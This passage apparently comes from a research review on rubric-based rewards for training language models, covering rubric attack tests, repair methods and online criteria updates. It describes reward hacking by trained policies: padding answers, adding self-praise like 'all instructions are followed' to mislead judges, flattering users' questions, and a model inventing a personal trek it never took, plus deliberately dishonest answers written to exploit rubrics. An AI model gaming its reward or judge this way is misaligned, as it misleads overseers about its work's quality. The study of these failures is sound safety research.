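People who write rubrics have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria carry 22.5%.

### Longer answers and more false claims

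Average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of factual claims, including false ones, grew with it. Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether these changes were correlated with rubric scores by following 200 prompts (500 for length) through eight checkpoints. They first subtracted each prompt's average, because hard prompts have both low rubric scores and many errors, which would otherwise hide the relationship.

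| Correlation with | Presence criteria met | Absence criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of false claims | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

The last row affects how to read the others. Meeting more presence criteria went with more false claims, but not with a higher error rate. If 5% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has one false claim and an answer with 60 has three. The panel's scale for factual correctness gives a 5 for one or two errors and a 3 for three or four, so the longer answer gets a lower mark despite having the same error rate. Counting errors may be the right way to mark medical advice, since one false claim can hurt someone, but it means the lower factual score doesn't show that the policy's error rate rose.

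The criteria that check for false statements seem to have done little. Their correlation with the number of false claims was 0.04, but it should have been clearly negative if the checks worked. So the rubric gave accuracy too little weight, and even strong judges enforced the accuracy criteria poorly.

All of this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in false claims. Rubric scores, length and claims all rose during training, and subtracting each prompt's average doesn't remove that shared trend. Establishing the cause would require training policies on rubrics that differ only in their balance of presence and absence criteria.

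Other studies support parts of the explanation. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compared binary marks for each criterion with a three-level scale. Binary marks led to higher training rewards but a lower average on medical benchmarks, 49.3 against 51.5, and the paper suggests that the policy may have been padding its answers to collect credits. Because the scales differ, only the benchmark scores are directly comparable. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), rubric training under several judges made answers much longer, while adding an explicit length penalty kept them short without lowering the reward. Much of the extra text apparently added nothing to the reward, but without the penalty there was no incentive to cut it.

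### Did the answers really get worse?

The claim that training made the answers worse depends on trusting the judges more when they don't have the rubric. But the instructions for these "rubric-free" judges set out the five dimensions, two of which, conciseness and relevance, penalise padding. The judges were also told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The trained policy tends to write answers much like the first kind. The judges were therefore using a short general rubric with different priorities, which may explain some of the reversal.

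If the prompt had not asked for concision, the judges might have preferred the longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in judges' rankings on one set of medical questions, and with a higher rubric score. The panel's preference for the shorter answers is more credible because it goes against this common bias, but the request for concision weakens that evidence.

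Human judgements of whether the trained policy's answers were better overall could settle this, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't collect them. The experts who checked the panel marked only individual criteria, on answers from other models.

The closest available evidence is mixed. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, the rubric-trained policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lost 28.1 points on physicians' criteria and gained 5.5 on coverage. When the judge was Doubao-lite, which is from the same model family as the training judge, the policy lost 8.2 points and gained 17.7. But the policy trained by Mahmoud and colleagues improved on HealthBench, which also uses physicians' criteria. Experts in the study by Goel and colleagues also preferred the rubric-trained plans, although those plans had a word limit and came from a run that was stopped early.

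Human preferences are not a perfect standard either. *JudgmentBench* (2026) pairs experts' rubric scores with their preferences between answers, and warns against reading its results as an uncritical endorsement of comparing answers over scoring them with rubrics.

Rubrics can also be fairly complete. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists reviewed AI-written follow-ups to their own papers, and the researchers checked whether rubrics written beforehand had anticipated the criticisms. Depending on the group of criticisms, 89% to 100% were addressed by at least one criterion, much better coverage than the medical results would suggest. But general-purpose frontier models wrote those follow-ups. A policy trained against the rubrics would have had an incentive to find gaps in them.

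### When judges prefer AI text to an expert's

Work at Meta gives a reason to distrust both direct comparison and rubric-based grading. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges. When asked which version was better, the judges chose the model's text in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When they used a standard rubric, generated for each paper using a prompt written by GPT-5.6, the model's text scored higher every time.

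These rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results, and they gave a higher score to a section that summarised the whole paper than to one whose author had deliberately left things out. Training against them would reward the same kind of summary, but no policy had been trained this way, so the result isn't an example of reward hacking. The test also depends on the expert's section being better, which is a reasonable assumption for carefully selected papers, but no independent readers checked this.

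The remedy was to learn rubrics from expert writing. Li, Jin and colleagues call the result expert-aligned rubrics, and produce them in a loop:

1. A generator writes a rubric for each example, following a general prompt.
2. A judge scores the expert's text and the model's text with that rubric.
3. Another model reads the prompt, the score gap and the failed examples, and revises the prompt to widen the gap in the expert's favour. The prompt has a maximum length, so it can't just accumulate requirements.

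They ran this for seven rounds on 52 examples from 13 papers. On the five papers held out for validation, the average score for the experts' text rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the score for the model's text fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded being selective, writing concisely and keeping to the section's purpose.

The loop might learn to recognise human authorship instead of good writing. To test this, Li, Jin and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with human papers of different quality. The best human papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6, the middling ones 0.95 higher and the weakest 0.37 higher. The rubrics clearly track quality to some extent, but they may also favour human text, since even the weakest human papers scored higher.

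They then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on the learned rubrics, wrote new rubrics to catch the trained model's remaining faults, and trained again. They used a third set of rubrics only for testing. The scores below are scaled so that the expert's text gets 10.

| Qwen3.5-27B | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
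| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the model beat the expert on the rubrics it had trained on, but lost 3.4 points on the second set and gained nothing on the third. Even a rubric fitted to expert writing was incomplete enough that training raised the score without improving the writing in general. The second round reversed the loss and raised the score on the third set.

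Something similar happened with fiction. After one round of training on story continuation, the rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the original text. The higher score did not require sentences that long. When Li, Jin and colleagues added a small program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. Training on Wikipedia articles raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, which they attribute partly to a weak training judge.

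Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed when announcing the work in September 2026 that it had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that this claim rested on 38 human judgements. The researchers made all of them in blind comparisons, preferring the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. These large margins suggest that readers could see the improvement. But the comparison did not include a model trained on standard rubrics, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from aligning the rubrics with experts. It also did not include the experts' own text, so the scores close to 10 still rest on a model's judgement.

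## How often do generated rubrics reward a bad answer written to satisfy them?

Researchers can test whether a rubric rewards bad answers without the time and expense of training a policy. They have a capable model read the rubric and write a bad answer designed to satisfy it, then check whether that answer scores well. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to rubrics from eleven models. The attack succeeded on 8% to 26% of the tasks in the paper's main set, depending on which model wrote the rubrics.

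### Questions that the evidence can't answer

Each of the 169 tasks pairs a question that demands a firm conclusion with a small packet of documents that can't support one. Answers may use only the packet, so an honest answer has to explain what prevents a firm conclusion. For example, the evidence may be too thin, credible sources may contradict each other, or the question may require a complete list that nobody could compile.

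Every task also has a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must say and what it may not claim. One of the researchers checked all the certificates by hand. A certificate has to rule out unsupported denials as well as unsupported claims. An early one, for a question about vitamin D and mortality, accepted a flat "no" even though the packet showed only that the evidence was insufficient.

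The test has four steps:

1. The generator reads the question and the packet and writes a rubric that scores answers from 0 to 100. Its instructions don't mention that the question might be unanswerable.
2. The attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer that should score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score the attacker's answer and an honest answer written in advance, without knowing which is which.
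4. The oracle, again Opus 5, checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

Let $J$ be the judge's score, $a^*$ the attacker's answer and $a_0$ the honest one. The rubric counts as exploited if

$$J(a^*) \geq J(a_0) \quad \text{and} \quad a^* \text{ violates the certificate}.$$

A rubric passes the test if it scores the honest answer higher than the dishonest one, so a harsh rubric that gives them 40 and 30 still passes. A tie counts as a failure, but only five of the 514 recorded successful attacks were ties.

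### How a rubric came to reward "0.0%"

One task is to give the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage to one decimal place, with no hedging and complete fidelity to the evidence. The packet contains excerpts from a 2022 review that found no trials on preventing infection, and only very uncertain evidence on whether the drug prevents death or deterioration in hospital patients. The packet gives no probability of prevention, so an honest answer would say that nobody can derive one from it.

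Claude Sonnet wrote this rubric for the task:

| What earns full credit | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives one percentage with one decimal place | 15 |
| Uses no hedging | 15 |
| Gives 0.0% for preventing infection, because there are no trials | 20 |
| Gives 0.0% or a figure near 50% for hospital patients | 20 |
| Justifies the number from the definition of very low certainty | 15 |
| Gives a number consistent with the above and explains it | 10 |
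| Uses only the supplied evidence | 5 |

The attacker answered that the probability is 0.0% and scored 100. The honest answer scored 36, partly because the rubric's notes give a refusal no points on the first two criteria. The judge made no mistake, so a better judge wouldn't have helped. The rubric itself awards points for wrongly inferring from a lack of trials that a drug has no effect. By contrast, the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied mostly failed to penalise faults.

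Deleting the 0.0% criterion for infection wouldn't fix the rubric, because the attacker's answer would still get all 80 remaining points and the honest answer would get at most 36. The criterion for hospital patients should also have been a warning, since evidence that fits both 0% and 50% can't determine a single figure. The generator seems to have accepted the user's demand for a number and then picked one to reward.

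### Failure rates and the hard set

The table shows how often the attack succeeded against each generator's rubrics. The main set has 150 of the 169 tasks. The hard set has 45, chosen because earlier attacks on them had succeeded.

| Source of the rubric | Main set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11 | 42 |
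| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17 | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 | 82 |
| One generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | | 64 |
| Rubrics written from the certificates | | 0 |

Newer and larger models generally wrote safer rubrics, though most differences between adjacent models in the table are too small to trust. The type of task mattered more. For Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded on 52% to 60% of main-set tasks with insufficient evidence, 16% to 24% of those with conflicting sources, and none of those with a false premise, so a different mix of tasks would have given quite different averages. Because every task is impossible by design, even the main-set rates are weak evidence about rubrics for ordinary prompts.

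The hard set overstates the problem much more, because it includes only tasks on which the attack had succeeded against at least two of three reference generators, apparently the same three Claude models. On the main set, Opus 5 had 12 failures on the 26 tasks that are also in the hard set and none on the other 124. The selection also seems to distort the ranking. GPT-5.4 mini did worse than Haiku 4.5 on the main set but better on the hard set, as one would expect if tasks were selected partly because Haiku had failed on them.

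When Qin and colleagues had the three Claude models write new rubrics for the hard set, the rates fell from 71% to 63%, from 96% to 82% and from 98% to 82%. Some of that drop is probably regression to the mean. Any single result also depends heavily on luck. Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks the attack succeeded against some of them but not others.

The result of 0 out of 45 shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these tasks, but the comparison is close to circular because the rubrics came from the same certificates that the oracle uses. Any error in a certificate would affect both the rubric and the oracle.

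Seven of the eleven generators did worse on the hard set than the generic rubric. That rubric is the same for every task, asks for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalises hedging. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria guide the attacker to the false claim. This fits the ivermectin case, but the hard set contains tasks on which generated rubrics had already failed, which biases the comparison against them. Among the generators that apparently weren't used to select the tasks, only GPT-5.4 mini is clearly above the generic rubric's 64%.

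### Adding safety guidance

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the generators would do better if told to value honesty. They added an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, without hinting that the question was unanswerable. On the hard set, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. With one rubric per task, only the Sonnet 5 result is statistically significant, and it wouldn't be after correcting for three comparisons.

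The instruction probably helps, but many rubrics still fail. Across the three models, failures fell from 31 to 20 on tasks with insufficient evidence and only from 27 to 23 on tasks with conflicting sources.

A generator could also lower its failure rate by rewarding refusals even when a task is answerable. Qin and colleagues checked for this with 48 answerable control tasks, most of which look like traps. Rubrics from the three older Claude models ranked the correct answer above both a needless refusal and a confident error in all 144 cases. But the generic rubric also made neither mistake on the controls, so this check catches only very bad rubrics. Qin and colleagues did not run it on the rubrics written with the safety guidance.

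### How much depends on the oracle

In 2,100 recorded attacks, the oracle flagged 522 answers as dishonest because they violated the certificate. The rubric scored 514 of these at least as high as the honest answer, so the measured rate is nearly the same as the share of attacks flagged as dishonest.

Qin and colleagues tested how much this verdict depends on which model serves as the oracle. They changed only the oracle, keeping the same 45 of Opus 5's rubrics, GPT-5.5's attacks on them and the judge's scores.

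| Oracle | Successful attacks | Rate (%) | Honest answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 | 33.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 | 75.6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 | 66.7 | 0 |

All three oracles rejected the 15 attacks that Opus 5 rejected, but they disagreed about 21 others. The disagreement may come partly from the definition of honesty, under which an answer fails if it omits anything the certificate requires. A strict oracle can therefore fail an answer for leaving out a caution even if everything in it is true. Of the three "honest" answers that GPT-5.6 Sol rejected, two omit required content and the third attributes a figure to the wrong source.

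A small human check supports the lower rate. One of the researchers graded 40 answers without seeing the oracle's labels and agreed with Opus on 38. Of the 13 attack answers that Opus had accepted, the researcher rejected only one. But these were different answers, and the only grader had helped build the benchmark, so the check is weak evidence for choosing between Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol is right, the 8% to 26% range is probably far too low. Nobody has rerun all eleven generators with another oracle, so their ranking could change too.

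### Rubrics written from several points of view

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, used a similar attack to compare two ways of generating rubrics. They argue that a model asked to act as one general evaluator overlooks whole aspects of quality. In their method, the same model writes five short rubrics, one each as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. A program then pools the criteria and deletes exact duplicates.

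One prompt asks for an analysis of the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The single-role rubric gives its top weight to listing all the companies, while the multi-role rubric gives its top weight to admitting that this is impractical. The multi-role rubric includes that criterion twice, in slightly different words, because the program removes only exact copies. The sample answer that supposedly passes the single-role rubric discusses Apple and Amazon, so a judge that applied the listing criterion literally would fail it.

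For the hacking test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote both kinds of rubric for 400 prompts. For each rubric, GPT-4o then wrote an answer meant to meet every criterion but be poor in every other way, and rated its overall quality from 0 to 10. A higher rating meant that the rubric was harder to satisfy with a bad answer. Fu and colleagues present the ratings in a chart and conclude that single-role rubrics let low-quality answers score well.

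The comparison is less informative than it sounds, because pooling five rubrics usually produces a longer list of criteria. A longer list leaves an attacker fewer ways to write a bad answer, whoever wrote the criteria. In a separate test of accuracy, Fu and colleagues controlled for this by pooling five single-role rubrics. The multi-role rubrics still identified the best answer on RewardBench 2 more often (51.2% against 43.9%). They describe no such control for the hacking test, and no step in which a judge confirms that the bad answers satisfied the rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* includes such a step.

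### Using the attack to find missing criteria

*Rubricon* uses bad answers that satisfy a rubric to improve it. The method drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria in several steps. In one step, called negative probing, a model writes a poor answer that still meets the current rubric. A reviewer model sees the question and the answer, but not the rubric, and lists concrete defects. Another model call turns the relevant defects into new criteria. Hiding the rubric from the reviewer is sensible, since a reviewer that had read it might overlook the same defects the rubric misses.

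In one example, someone in a Nigerian village asks whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, is available there. Negative probing added one criterion on the difference between lidocaine creams and injections, and another on warning signs that call for urgent care. It also added a warning against injections by untrained people, which largely repeated an existing criterion.

*Rubricon* doesn't report how often its rubrics rewarded bad answers written to satisfy them, either before or after negative probing added about four criteria per rubric. It measures whether a generated rubric ranks eight models' answers in the same order as an expert's rubric. Negative probing raised the average rank correlation from 0.362 to 0.388, the largest gain of any step in the first round of refinement. The correlation reached 0.428 after two full rounds, so the rankings still differ a good deal from the experts'.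 *RubricArmor* (2026) does check that each repair lowers the bad answer's reward.

### From an attack to a training run

Unlike an attacker, a policy in training usually can't see the rubric. Qin and colleagues ran a milder test closer to this situation. Opus wrote a rubric for each of 18 hard tasks, and Sonnet wrote five answers to each task without seeing the rubric. The judge then used the rubric to score the answers. The top-scoring answer was honest in 13 tasks, and in the other five, none of the answers was honest. So 27.8% of the top-scoring answers violated the certificate, compared with 44.4% for a random choice.

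Rubrics that often fail under attack can therefore still push a model towards honesty. But choosing the best of five answers is very light optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most about 0.8. Gao and colleagues found that true quality typically rises at first even when the proxy is flawed. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy, so their results don't show whether a generator with an 8% failure rate would lead to less reward hacking than one with a 26% failure rate.

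The other two studies trained policies, but neither tracked reward hacking. In GRPO training, multi-role rubrics raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on the hard part of HealthBench to 32.1, compared with 28.7 for the best single-role rubrics. The advantage came mainly from communication (55.1 against 43.0) and instruction following, while accuracy was slightly lower (24.3 against 25.8). Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.739 on held-out HealthBench prompts when trained with *Rubricon*'s rubrics, compared with 0.708 for the strongest rival method. The advantage held with two other judges, but no run left out negative probing, so its contribution is unknown.

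A direct attack can overstate the danger from a loophole that appears in a single rubric. A policy might never try answering "0.0%" to the ivermectin question, and doing so would gain it little on other questions. An attack can also understate the danger, because the attacker writes one answer from the rubric's text, while a policy tries thousands and can discover mistakes by the judge that the text doesn't reveal. The loopholes most likely to matter in training are those that many rubrics share, but a failure rate only counts how many rubrics have a loophole of any kind. If most rubrics deduct points for hedging, for example, the policy can learn to sound certain about everything.

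## Does repairing or updating the rubric reduce hacking?

Developers can use bad answers that satisfy a rubric to find what it lacks and rewrite it. They can do this before training, after catching a policy exploiting the rubric, or continually while the policy learns. Researchers have tried all three and report better benchmark scores. But none of them tracked the training reward against an independent panel of judges, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, so the evidence that rewriting the rubric reduces hacking is mostly indirect.

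### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, attack each rubric and repair it before any policy trains on it. In one of their examples, the first rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia therefore gets full marks. Their system, RubricArmor, handles each prompt as follows:

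1. **Draft.** A model writes a list of equally weighted criteria from the prompt alone.
2. **Attack.** An attacker reads the criteria, writes an answer that should meet all of them but fail the task, and describes the defect.
3. **Confirm.** The training judge grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a quality judge that can't see the criteria decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. **Repair.** Another model call makes the smallest change that would catch the defect, such as adding a criterion about where Paris is.
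5. **Check.** The training judge regrades the same answer, which must now fail at least one criterion. A reviewer then checks that the change is justified and doesn't rule out other correct answers.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted repair. The attacker and the repairer have access to a record of earlier rounds, which helps them avoid undoing old fixes.

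Yang and colleagues first tested how well the rubrics could be used to pick the better of two answers. Over nine test sets, repair raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 77.1%. Zhang and colleagues' method, which refines rubrics on top answers, reached 74.0%. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals (4.7 criteria against 4.4 on one benchmark), so the gain doesn't come from checking more criteria.

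Writing out the bad answer was important. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, and on one set of difficult chat pairs the repaired rubrics were less accurate than the unrepaired ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that fixing unconfirmed defects can make a rubric penalise good answers. When the system wrote an answer with no deliberate flaw and skipped the quality judge, accuracy was 72.8%.

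However, higher accuracy may not mean more resistance to hacking. Each criterion has to state the facts that the judge needs, and many of the test questions have a correct answer. Several rounds of attack and repair give the generator more chances to work out that answer, which would raise accuracy even if no policy gamed the rubric. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, repair raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% when Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics. With GLM-5.1, whose first drafts were better, accuracy rose only from 85.4% to 86.3%.

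#### Training on the repaired rubrics

Yang and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies on 2,000 prompts from real conversations. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. BiGGen-Bench grades answers against criteria written for each task. The corrected columns adjust for length or style.

| Rubrics used in training | BiGGen-Bench | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected |
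|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 68.1 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| Unrepaired | 68.8 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 54.1 |
| Refined on top answers | 71.6 | 40.0 | 31.9 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| Repaired by RubricArmor | 72.1 | 39.6 | 33.6 | 56.7 | 56.6 |

Across the three policies, RubricArmor had the best score in 13 of 15 comparisons. It also led every comparison that corrects for length or style, which Yang and colleagues call "indirect evidence" of less hacking. These results suggest that RubricArmor's policies gained less from padding than its rivals' did, but correcting for length and style wouldn't reveal other kinds of hacking.

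HealthBench provides some further support, because the training didn't use its criteria. On its hardest prompts, the same policy's score rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with repaired rubrics and to 29.6 with unrepaired ones. But a policy can hack a good deal and still improve its score. The policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge also finished well above its starting score on HealthBench.

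RubricArmor's training runs were also short, at about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128). Steps aren't strictly comparable between studies, but Wang and colleagues saw hacking with their planted biases begin at step 68 at the earliest, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw HealthBench scores under their weak judge start to fall only after step 200. RubricArmor's runs may have ended before any difference in resistance could appear.

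A more direct test would have a new attacker try to exploit the finished rubrics. Qin and colleagues ran this test on theirs, but Yang and colleagues don't report one. More than half of the prompts stopped early, which can mean either that the attacker found no flaw or that the system rejected the repairs. The same model drafted, attacked, repaired and reviewed the rubrics, and judged quality, so a defect it can't detect would get past every stage.

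### Adding criteria against known tricks

It takes less work to wait until a policy hacks the reward and then forbid what it did. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdvancedIF* while training Llama 4 Maverick at Meta to follow complicated instructions. Their method, RIFL, uses a rubric generator fine-tuned on thousands of expert-written rubrics. Early in training, the policy started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high rewards.

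He et al. responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without odd artefacts such as wordy self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence. They also fine-tuned the judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's.

RIFL's reward probably helps these criteria work, because an answer gets 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has eight ordinary criteria plus the one against self-evaluation, all equally weighted, and an honest answer meets six of the eight. Under the usual rubric reward, it scores 7/9, or 0.78. If the policy adds a boast that persuades the judge to pass the other two, the answer loses the point for avoiding self-evaluation, but its score still rises to 8/9, or 0.89. Under RIFL's reward, both answers get 0. The drawback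 is that a boast the judge fails to recognise could now raise the reward from 0 to 1.

He et al. state that the new criteria "fully address" the problem, but their evidence is qualitative. Without the criteria, the policy tended to write artefacts or overlong answers, though they don't report how often. The benchmark results compare the finished policy only with the original model, so they don't isolate the effect of the two criteria. The score rose from 51.4 to 58.1 on AdvancedIF, with o3-mini as an outside judge, and from 89.9 to 90.0 on IFEval, where there was little room to improve.

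Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used a stricter version of the same idea for creative and empathetic writing. In early runs, their policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They examined answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into types, and wrote a separate rubric to detect two of them, praising the user's question in the opening sentence and praising the answer itself. An answer that does either gets no reward, however good the rest of it is.

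Huang and colleagues say this defence prevented sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, and let them train for longer. They give no figures for this and report no run without the defence. Their model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but its IFEval score fell by nearly two points.

The detection rubric is also narrow. It checks only the first sentence for praise of the question, so a policy could move the compliment to the second sentence. Most of its patterns for self-praise require either a phrase like "this response is", a note at the end or a bold label. Read literally, the patterns would miss "all instructions are followed", which misled Meta's judge.

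One of Huang and colleagues' published answers suggests that a model can violate the style rubric in ways that neither of the two checks would catch. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model explained that it is an AI and has no such experiences. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, in which its body was "a symphony of ache". Huang and colleagues present this as an example of human-like style, but the rubric asks for plain, restrained and authentic writing, and this is an ornate account of something that never happened.

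Still, it is worth patching rubrics against self-praise. Two teams found this trick in 2025, and it reappeared when Liu and Wang trained a policy on Rubric-ARM. Because it has appeared in such different systems, it will probably appear again, and a criterion against it is easy to add.

### Writing new criteria as the policy changes

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that no fixed rubric can anticipate everything a policy will do. Their method adds criteria at every training step. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight answers, and eight more come from a control model, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover. It is also instructed to identify reward hacking. It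 turns what it finds into new criteria, and another model call merges duplicates. The roughly eight new criteria that remain count towards the reward at that same step.

Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. Let $w_I$ be the weights of the missing criteria, $g_{\text{true}}$ the gradient that the complete rubric would give, and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the gradient that the actual rubric gives. Then

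$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of everything missing. Each valid criterion that the method adds lowers this limit. The argument assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the new criteria really belong in the complete rubric.

An example from Rezaei and colleagues shows how the second assumption can fail. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. Two answers mention it. One adds an irrelevant remark about solubility, and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is false because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Rezaei and colleagues cite the second addition as a virtue that the rubric overlooks. A criterion based on it would reward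 a false claim, and the method has no step like RubricArmor's quality judge to catch this.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on general prompts. The win rates in the first column come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged responses without a rubric and had no role in training.

| Reward | Win rate | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
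| None (the policy before training) | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| 1-to-10 rating | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Synthetic rubrics | 52.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human-written rubrics | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written, plus a fixed general requirement | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written, plus new criteria (control: original model) | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Human-written, plus new criteria (control: previous step) | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

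The new criteria raised the win rate by about six points over human-written rubrics alone. An outside judge decided the wins, which makes this better evidence than the training reward, but the judge compared only final answers and didn't measure hacking over the course of training. On AlpacaEval, the two online versions gained 24 and 25 points before the correction for length and only 3.3 and 2.2 after it, so much of the apparent improvement probably came from longer answers.

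The row with a fixed requirement gives a rare direct comparison between a patch and continual updating. It uses the requirement that Viswanathan and colleagues had added to all their checklists. Online updating clearly beat this patch in three of the four columns, but after the length correction, the version that used the previous step as its control was ahead by only 0.1.

It's unclear whether the method works by detecting new reward hacks. If it did, the original model should be a better control than the policy from the previous step, because its answers would lack any habit learned in training. The previous policy would usually have the habit too. But the two controls did about equally well on general prompts. On expert science prompts, the original model had a higher win rate (61.0 against 56.5) but slightly lower scores on the other measures. The benefit may come largely from comparing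 any two answers and adding detail to the rubric.

The criteria themselves support the same conclusion. In Rezaei and colleagues' analysis, only 7.7% of the samples fell into the group concerned with gaming the rubric. For one chemistry question, the method added 13 criteria to an expert's 20. Most of the additions reward more content, such as purification steps, reaction monitoring, economic analysis and advice on scaling up, while one rewards concision. Rubrics already tend to reward including content more than leaving it out, so additions like these could worsen the imbalance.

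### Keeping only the criteria that separate answers

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) updates rubrics for a harder task, in which an 8-billion-parameter policy searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and writes a permanent set of criteria. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's answers to the question, along with what the policy found in its searches, and writes two kinds of temporary criteria. Positive criteria reward new information or other strengths that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative criteria penalise bad habits, including reward hacking. For example, a negative criterion can penalise the policy for copying its sources word for word so that every citation matches perfectly.

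To stop the list from growing indefinitely, Shao and colleagues delete any temporary criterion that gives all the answers the same score. They rank the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keep those at the top. The following invented example traces a criterion against copying through training, with four answers per question:

| Situation | Scores | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
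| One answer copies its sources | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.43 | Stays if it ranks high enough |
| Every answer copies | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Deleted |
| No answer copies | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Deleted |

Deleting a criterion that gives every answer the same score doesn't affect training at that step, because GRPO ignores it. But this means a criterion that penalises copying is deleted once the policy stops copying, and GPT-4.1 has to detect the copying again if it returns. The ranking also uses the standard deviation of each criterion's scores and ignores its importance. With eight answers, a layout criterion that half of them meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a criterion that catches a dangerous error in one of them has 0.33, so the layout criterion ranks higher.

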